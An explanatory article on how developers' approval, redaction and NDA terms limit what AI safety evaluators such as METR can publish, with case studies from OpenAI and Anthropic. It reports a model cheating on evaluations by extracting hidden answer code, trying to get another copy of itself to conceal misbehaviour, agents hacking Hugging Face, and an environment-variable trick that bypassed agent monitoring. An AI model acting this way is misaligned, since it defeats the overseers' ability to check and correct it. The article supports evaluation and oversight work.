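# How AI safety evaluators keep funders and developers from vetoing published findings

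## How a developer or funder can stop a finding from being published

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation that tests AI companies' models or checks their safety claims. Its staff might measure how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or try to evade the software a company uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Outsiders have few other ways to learn such things. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (November 2026), AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. An evaluator's report is a check on the companies only if the evaluator can publish unfavourable results.

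An evaluation report involves three parties. The developer, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude), builds the model. The evaluator tests it. The funder pays for the testing, and may be a donor, a foundation, a government or a developer. For example, OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing models.

Evaluators need the developer's cooperation because the developer controls what they test. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased one, or to the logs and code that show how the company supervises its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside tests have used an external interface, which reveals little about those internal practices. It recommends embedded evaluators,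 who are outsiders working inside the developer with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started on such terms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models from several developers since 2023.

Evaluators also need money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does accept non-monetary support. Its *Featured Research* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which developers measure model use. Donations may not be enough to fund a whole profession. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers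 pay into a common fund, which would make them funders as well.

Developers have legitimate reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers also worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and the evidence for a risk.

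### Veto, redaction right and accuracy review

A veto is a right to stop a report from being published. A contract that requires the developer's approval before publication gives the developer a veto, even if the contract doesn't call it one. A no-veto clause lets the evaluator publish its conclusions without that approval. A redaction right is narrower than a veto because it only lets the developer remove specified information from a report that will still be published. An accuracy review is weaker still, because the developer can only point out errors in the draft, and the evaluator decides what to change.

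Anthropic can stop some outside evaluators from publishing and can require others to redact their findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that the company was developing in October 2026. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the two higher levels don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. They may dispute those redactions in public as long as they don't reveal the withheld information. METR is at the highest level.

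Developers can also have a right of reply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving a company a defined opportunity to respond to the final findings and dispute them with reasons. A skilled panel would assess technical disagreements. A company that loses the dispute still has its response on the record, but it cannot stop the report from being published.

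A developer's right to redact a report can amount to a veto if nothing limits what the developer may remove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such limits. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Reuters saw a contract with language that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learned through its access to the developer, the evaluator needs consent to publish the finding itself.

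### One finding, from contract to publication

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that one system covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) changed the label on an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring entirely. This finding became public, but a developer that wanted to stop one like it from being published could have done so at seven points.

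Before any testing, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids it to reveal what it learns. If the NDA contains no right to publish, the evaluator has to ask permission to report each finding. Confidentiality also limits what staff can say elsewhere. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that bars staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information and lets only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Under such a policy, an employee who knew of the monitoring gap could not bring it up in an interview. NDAs often come with rules on notes and copies, so an evaluator may also leave without the records it would need to prove its findings.

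A developer can prevent a finding by refusing the evaluator access. METR described some of the weaknesses at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. If a developer withheld the relevant code or offered only the finished model, an evaluator would probably never find such weaknesses. A developer can also decline the review altogether. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who choose case by case whether to invite an evaluator may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

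Once a draft exists, a developer with a right of approval can refuse to give it. It may seldom need to, because it can use the threat of refusal to bargain over wording. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no actual harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. A developer could make the same argument about a monitoring gap that no agent has yet exploited. Accounts differ on how often developers ask for this power. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October 2026. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves approval over reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

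A developer can allow a report to be published but redact its main finding. Anthropic might reasonably have asked METR to withhold the name of the variable until engineers had closed the gap. But if it had redacted the whole mechanism, readers would have learned only that the monitoring had "weaknesses", not how easily an agent could exploit them. Redactions caused a similar problem in November 2026 for a different METR report, on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. According to KSL, METR said Anthropic's redactions limited how it could convey its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to speed up. With a redaction statement, a note on whether the developer removed material and whether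 the conclusions depended on it, readers at least know when something is missing.

A developer can hold back a finding by delaying it, without ever refusing publication. An accuracy review with no deadline has the effect of a veto for as long as it lasts, and developers change their internal systems so often that a finding may describe software no longer in use by the time it appears. Some delay is sensible, because attackers can use a published vulnerability until someone fixes it. But the fix can be quick. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to repair another bug METR had found, which left some agent activity unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues would therefore put a time limit on the developer's check for factual errors, and METR proposed in October 2026 that developers accept timely publication.

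The developer can also end the engagement before there is a report. If the NDA covers the existence of the work, the evaluator cannot announce that it has left or explain why, and nobody outside can tell a cancelled review from one that never began. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which an exit clause would let the developer block the findings but require it to let the public know that the engagement took place, with its purpose and dates. They think this might persuade hesitant developers to take part, although it would also let them suppress adverse findings.

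The threat of losing future access or money can deter an evaluator from publishing a finding even if the contract gives no one the right to block it. Developers take part voluntarily, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators who need the next model may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to it. Individual staff may feel it too if they hope to work for the developer later. A funder can write an approval right into a contract, but even a donor with no rights over the text can decline to renew a grant. Fear of losing access or money is the hardest kind of pressure to document, because an evaluator that softens its own draft leaves no record of a refused approval or a redaction.

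### What blocking does to the public record

In a hypothetical example, evaluators carry out 100 evaluations and find a serious problem in 20. Developers block 15 of those 20 reports, and the other 85 reports are published. Even if every published report is accurate, a reader who counts them will conclude that 5.9% of evaluations (5 of 85) find a serious problem, when the true figure is 20%.

If a share *p* of evaluations finds a serious problem and developers block a share *b* of those reports, the share of published reports that describe a serious problem is *p*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *pb*). With *p* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.75, that is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%.

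Now suppose that developers may still block a report but the evaluator must announce that they did so. The same 100 evaluations produce different public records depending on how developers deal with the 15 bad ones:

| What happens to the 15 | Reports published | Unfavourable reports | Announced blocks | Rate of serious problems a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators publish them | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
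| Developers block them silently | 85 | 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Developers block them, evaluators announce it | 85 | 5 | 15 | between 5% and 20% |
| Developers refuse access beforehand | 85 | 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Evaluators soften the findings | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |

Readers can learn from the announcements that there were 100 evaluations and that 15 results are missing, though not what the missing reports found. The rate of serious problems is therefore between 5%, if none of the missing reports contained one, and 20%, if all of them did. Readers can also see which developers blocked publication and ask them why. That makes blocking less attractive, since a company with a moderately bad report may prefer publishing it to having people imagine a worse one.

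The wording of the announcement matters. Charnock and colleagues caution that a bare statement that a review took place could create a false sense of security, if people take participation as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. In the example, a reader who counted the 15 announcements as clean results would estimate 5%, which is further from the truth than if there had been no announcements. Legitimate secrecy also makes the announcements less informative. If developers also blocked 15 favourable reports to protect trade secrets, there would be 30 announcements, and the possible range would widen to between 5% and 35%.

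An announcement rule does not address the last two rows of the table. A developer that can guess which reviews will go badly and declines them leaves the same record as one that silently blocks reports, and there is no evaluation for anyone to announce. A softened report looks like any other favourable report. Publication rights therefore achieve little unless the evaluator also has secure access and can survive annoying the people it depends on.

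### Where the practice started

The early evaluations had hardly any of these protections. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. Many people took this work for auditing, and METR later asked them not to regard it as having "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. METR did all of this work under NDA, with neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release.

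METR added that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4 tests supports this. The evaluators received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not). They never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. So even with a full right to publish, they could only have reported on a weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

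In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued that outside evaluation could improve a company's own risk assessment but would give the public accountability only if the evaluator could publish. He also argued that companies were making very little use of outside evaluators. Many people in AI safety believed that METR had continuing access to models before release, but as far as he could tell, it had received no special access since the 2023 tests. From public information he initially counted only one recent case of a company sharing a model with an evaluator before release, Google DeepMind's with the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which he called minimal. He later corrected the post to include other outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He distinguished evaluation from the "external red-teaming" that companies liked to cite, in which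 several experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour. He estimated that an evaluation suite took around 10,000 hours to develop.

Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. Someone from METR's side of the project confirmed that keeping a model running for outsiders had been painful while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems, though he thought it was simple once the set-up was in place. In a separate exchange, a defender of Anthropic's policy argued that no third party was then capable of a strong audit, and cited METR's clarification as evidence. This argument was somewhat circular, because METR had declined to call its work an audit because of the NDA and poor access, both of which the developers could change. A critic replied that Anthropic could promise METR better access before release and let it publish something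 about what it found, which is roughly what METR's later agreements with developers provided.

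## Developer approval of evaluators' reports

An approval clause requires an evaluator to send its draft to the developer and wait for permission before publishing. The appendix to OpenAI's blog post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, they don't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and they submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Because approval is a separate condition, a tester that had removed everything confidential from its draft would still need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

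The same excerpt defines confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. If a tester finds that an unreleased model lies to its users in 5% of conversations, that finding is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI didn't tell the tester about it and may not have known it.

Releasing the model only partly lifts this restriction. The definition depends on what the public can use on the date the tester proposes to publish, and it treats each version of a model separately. In November 2025, METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, attempt two long software projects five times each. Three of the five attempts used an early version. If METR's agreement had contained this definition, the results of those three attempts would have stayed confidential even after OpenAI released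 the finished model.

A second excerpt makes both the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement confidential. Read literally, it would stop a tester from telling readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. A third, more permissive excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on a publicly available version of the model. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so it's possible that no tester signed all three.

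The excerpts don't list acceptable reasons for refusing approval, set a deadline for OpenAI's answer, or give a procedure for settling disagreements. If OpenAI refuses, the tester can rewrite the draft, wait for a release that allows it to publish some of its results, or give up on the report.

### Whether OpenAI's policy amounts to a veto

OpenAI says that it reviews and approves testers' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Testers can therefore expect objections on those two grounds, but the approval requirement gives OpenAI a veto, and nothing in the published excerpts stops it from withholding approval for other reasons.

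Even if OpenAI objected only on these two grounds, it could still block many findings. Almost any finding about an unreleased model is confidential under the definition above. Accuracy can also be a matter of judgment. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement.

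Someone at a developer could argue in good faith that two of those three figures are wrong and shouldn't appear. In an accuracy review, METR would consider the argument and decide for itself, whereas an approval clause leaves the decision to the developer. There is no indication that OpenAI raised such an objection to the Sol report, but its power to approve the post would have allowed it to enforce one.

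Evaluators benefit from hearing what developers know. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR then based its main results on data collected after that warning. METR had good reason to act on the information, so OpenAI didn't need the power to block the report to get the error fixed.

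In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI said it no longer seeks approval rights over full reports.

### The terms METR has published under

METR usually states its terms in the report itself, so they can be compared over time. Three of the reports below are evaluations of new OpenAI models. The fourth is about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they found in six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

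| Report | OpenAI's power over publication | Limits on that power | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review before publication, under a policy of approving testers' publications | Stated purpose: confidentiality and accuracy | METR removed three kinds of material, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Communications and legal teams had to approve the post | Informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
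| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Same informal understanding | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone; investigators stand by their conclusions |

The reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a "note on independence", which discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post. In a footnote to each note, METR explains that it understood OpenAI to be checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But METR concedes that OpenAI would have had the legal right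 to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore asked readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

The concession about non-public information covers the main conclusion of METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. METR judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely, over the next six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to become able to survive and acquire resources outside human control. METR also measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but anyone with access to the released model could attempt a similar measurement.

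To reach that conclusion, METR extended the trend in time horizons and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of about 13.5 hours by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper bound. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in the bound. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances, for example that the company had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide relevant information. So if OpenAI had objected, METR might still have published the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes, but OpenAI could have blocked the forecast that relied on its private information.

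The choice of reviewers at the developer also matters. Lawyers are an obvious choice for checking whether a report breaches an NDA. If the only concern is intellectual property, it is odder to include the communications team, whose job is to look after the company's reputation. The engineers who built a system would be better at recognising a trade secret in a description of it. In its footnotes, METR does not accuse communications staff of trying to soften anything, but an evaluator that knows they will read the draft has some reason to expect objections about tone.

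The Hugging Face terms differed from the earlier ones in two ways. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, so it could not have kept the investigation's existence secret. The report also describes OpenAI's power as a right to redact, with no requirement that its staff approve the whole post. The investigators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe redactions and stated at the top of the report whether any important ones remained unexplained.

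The right to redact was still very broad. The investigators' evidence was agents' messages and transcripts that OpenAI had given them, nearly all of it non-public. If OpenAI had used its right fully, readers would have learned that an investigation took place but very little about what it found. OpenAI also saw the investigators' work before publishing its own report on the incident, which the investigators did not see in advance.

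The August report describes more influence from OpenAI over its wording than the two earlier notes do, even though OpenAI no longer had to approve the text. METR had said that it did not change the tone of either model evaluation, but Wijk and colleagues say they edited the August report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Some of these edits may have made the report fairer or clearer, but readers can't tell without seeing the earlier drafts. Either way, a developer can affect how a report reads even when the evaluator is free to reject its suggestions.

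METR's embedded team at Anthropic can publish without approval, subject to redactions, under terms that Reuters reported on 15 October 2026. On 20 October METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report. In it, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from thezvi's newsletter. The embedded team's terms may not have applied to this review, because the same two organisations can agree to different terms for different projects, as the OpenAI reports show.

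### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report in a reply on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering), and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before publication. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

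His list is more informative than a general assurance that the redactions were minor. It also shows that a redaction can make a conclusion harder to check without changing it. The checklist was a set of questions that METR put to OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used the reasoning traces to help determine whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Two of the three kinds of removed material therefore came from evidence that METR, unlike its readers, saw in full and used to decide whether it could trust its own results.

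Leaving out a developer's exact words need not be a serious loss if the published summary is good. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report lists the assurances METR received from OpenAI, matches each to the assumption it supports, and says that METR believes the summary is accurate. A reader can therefore disagree with METR about whether a particular assurance is enough without seeing OpenAI's exact words. But the reader can't tell whether the original wording was more evasive than the summary suggests.

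Sato's defence also depends on what people use the report for. If an evaluation is a research collaboration that METR happens to publish, it makes sense for the company that supplied the private information to review the text. The defence is weaker if the developer presents the evaluation as a check on itself. In its post on external testing, OpenAI says that third-party assessments "add an independent layer of evaluation" and help to validate its safety claims. It cites METR's GPT-5 report as an example of work that testers published after OpenAI reviewed it. In its notes on later models, METR tells the public not to rely on such evaluations for formal accountability. Readers who see only OpenAI's description could easily trust these evaluations more than METR thinks they should.

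Showing readers what changed between drafts would help. METR did something close to this with a different document, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which used non-public material from Anthropic. METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version, each with an appendix on how the two differ. A developer could not agree to this for every draft, since some early drafts will contain real secrets, but an evaluator could at least list the changes it made to its conclusions after the developer's review.

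### Whether an unused veto does any harm

METR says it accepts approval rights because they let developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. It also says it wants to try out evaluation methods without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. The GPT-5.6 Sol report gives some support to the first reason. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have learned this by testing the released model.

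OpenAI also approved a report that was unflattering in places. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not insist on removing everything embarrassing, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a seriously damaging report, because METR's overall judgment was reassuring. METR did not think the model could fully automate AI research, and it saw OpenAI's detection and disclosure of the misbehaviour as a good sign about the company's monitoring.

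Statements that OpenAI did not change the evaluators' conclusions appear only in reports that OpenAI allowed METR to publish. There is no evidence that OpenAI blocked any others, but the published statements would look the same if it had, so they can't show that OpenAI has never used its veto.

A veto can also change what an evaluator writes even if the developer never uses it. For example, an evaluator might think that a frank draft would be worth 10 units to the public and have a 60% chance of approval, while a milder draft would be worth 7 and have a 95% chance. If nothing is published after a refusal, the expected value of submitting the frank draft is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and that of the milder draft is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. An evaluator that cared only about informing the public would therefore submit the milder draft. The developer would probably approve it without asking for changes, and the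 evaluator could truthfully tell readers so. Without the veto, the evaluator would have published the frank draft.

The result depends on what happens after a refusal. If the evaluator can submit the frank draft first and fall back on the milder one, its expected value rises to 6 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 7 = 8.66, so it should start with the frank one. This assumes that a refusal doesn't make the developer less likely to approve the second draft, and that there is time for another round. Time may be short, as when METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on 14 November 2025 and published the report on 19 November. On a schedule like that, an evaluator that wants to publish promptly has a reason to avoid anything that might start an argument.

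The Hugging Face report comes close to providing direct evidence of this kind of self-censorship. In an unusually candid footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they were conscious that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims.

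The investigators worried about losing future cooperation, which a no-veto clause would not have prevented. But a veto makes that pressure worse, because an evaluator who decides that a finding is important enough to risk the relationship might still fail to get it published.

Evaluators sometimes criticise developers despite these pressures. In its review of the Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published this conclusion even though it relies on Anthropic for access. However, we can't infer from one such review how many criticisms METR or other evaluators have toned down.

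An evaluator could avoid the problem by testing only released models, without asking permission. METR does this occasionally. It marks three of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list as having had no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. It marks every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model as a partnership. Without OpenAI's cooperation, METR would not have had the private assurances behind its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forecast or the internal incidents in its GPT-5.6 Sol report, which the public could not get from anyone else outside OpenAI.

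The better solution is to write the informal understanding into the contract. METR believed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and leave conclusions about risk alone. If OpenAI shared that belief, it would have given up little by promising in writing not to block those conclusions, while keeping a right to remove specific secrets. The promise would matter most when OpenAI badly wanted to stop a report, because an informal understanding is least reliable then. Anthropic has since accepted a similar arrangement for METR's embedded team. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. In its November 2026 assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that redactions had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

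## Redaction, and telling readers what was removed

A developer that gives up its veto usually wants to keep the right to redact. Without a statement about any redactions, readers couldn't tell whether a report was complete or missing its most important parts, so evaluators ask for the right to publish one in return.

METR set out terms of this kind on 14 October 2026, in a post on its approach to risk assessment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from three weeks later, shows how these terms work in practice. The report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

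METR's October proposals also covered what happens before there is a draft. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let evaluators disclose limits on their access. Disclosing those limits matters because information that a developer never hands over can't show up as a redaction. A developer could withhold awkward material from the start, and the redaction statement could then truthfully report that nothing was removed.

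Telling readers whether the findings depended on the removed material is more useful than telling them only that something was removed. Suppose a developer deletes ten passages from each of two reports. In one report the passages name servers and employees, and in the other they contain the measurements behind the main conclusion. A note saying only that the developer made redactions would be true of both reports and would give readers no reason to treat them differently.

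### Deciding which removals to mention

Someone has to decide whether a removal is important enough to mention. METR made that decision in an earlier pilot with several companies, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR would issue a "qualified" redaction statement if a removal was relevant enough to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. The published report omitted a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, but METR didn't qualify its statement or note those removals elsewhere in the report.

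It makes sense not to disclose every minor removal, since noting each one would be tedious and might reveal what was deleted. But small removals can add up. If a developer removes five of an evaluator's eight examples of a problem, readers see only three and may think the claim weaker than the evaluator does, even if none of the five was essential.

A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report Anthropic wrote about its own models in February 2026. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out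 the underlying evidence.

A statement that nothing was redacted also doesn't show that the evaluator was free to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported no redactions, but Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

Redaction does the least damage when the developer bases its case on information it is willing to publish. When METR reviewed an unredacted report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic had made its case mainly from information that it then released, so readers could follow most of the argument. The November 2026 assessment was much harder to publish this way because the evidence was about how Anthropic builds its models.

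### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it again. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, figures on computing power, forecasts for a future model and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, the scope of the interviews was agreed beforehand and was wide, but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR.

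METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

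The main published measurement behind this conclusion uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes the progress in one year that previously took it 1.9 years, which METR rounds to two.

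METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) faster than before. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in R&D, though with significant uncertainty. It also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

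METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public version has only a summary.

METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said this table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it also said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

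METR conceded in the opening statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the report was not transparent about the evidence. Much of what Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thought ideal for questions this important.

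### What readers can still check

The redactions affected the report unevenly, as the benchmark trend and the analysis of bottlenecks show. Enough of the benchmark analysis is public for outsiders to argue with it. METR included Anthropic's unreleased models under codenames. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives the months their training finished, between July and October 2026.

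Readers can see that the case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models, which they have never used. Thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could still claim that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks that claim no longer holds when the unreleased models are included.

They can also question the statistics. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who knew only the headline interval would have ruled out an estimate of 1.1,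 which would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR also disclosed another weak point, the choice of baseline. It warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose AECI scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If 13 points a year would have been a more normal rate for the earlier period, the ratio falls to 19/13, or about 1.5. Critics can make this argument without seeing anything Anthropic redacted.

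However, readers can't check the scores of the unreleased models, because nobody outside Anthropic can test them. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models, and worked from records and interviews. METR's analysis is independent, but it relies on data from Anthropic.

Outsiders can check much less of the analysis of bottlenecks. METR considered whether a shortage of data, limits on better algorithms, or a lack of computing power for training or experiments might be holding Anthropic back. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted this analysis. Readers can still see METR's conclusion and its admission that it isn't very confident in its current view of the bottlenecks, because that view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

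That admission is honest and useful, but it also shows why the evidence matters. If METR changed its mind about computing power after seeing one internal chart, an expert on data centres might have interpreted the chart differently, but no outside expert can now examine it. Readers can examine the benchmark trend over the past year much more closely than METR's more worrying warning that progress could become faster, which still relies on the apparent lack of bottlenecks.

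Redaction can also give weak evidence too much prominence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa, and an employee's impression of their own productivity is a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve. But the figure stayed in the public version, and The Indian Express listed it among the report's key takeaways. If readers could see the stronger evidence, they would probably pay less attention to the polls.

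### The early warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on what Anthropic had said about these risks in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company would want an early warning before the risk becomes high.

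The disagreement appears to centre on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

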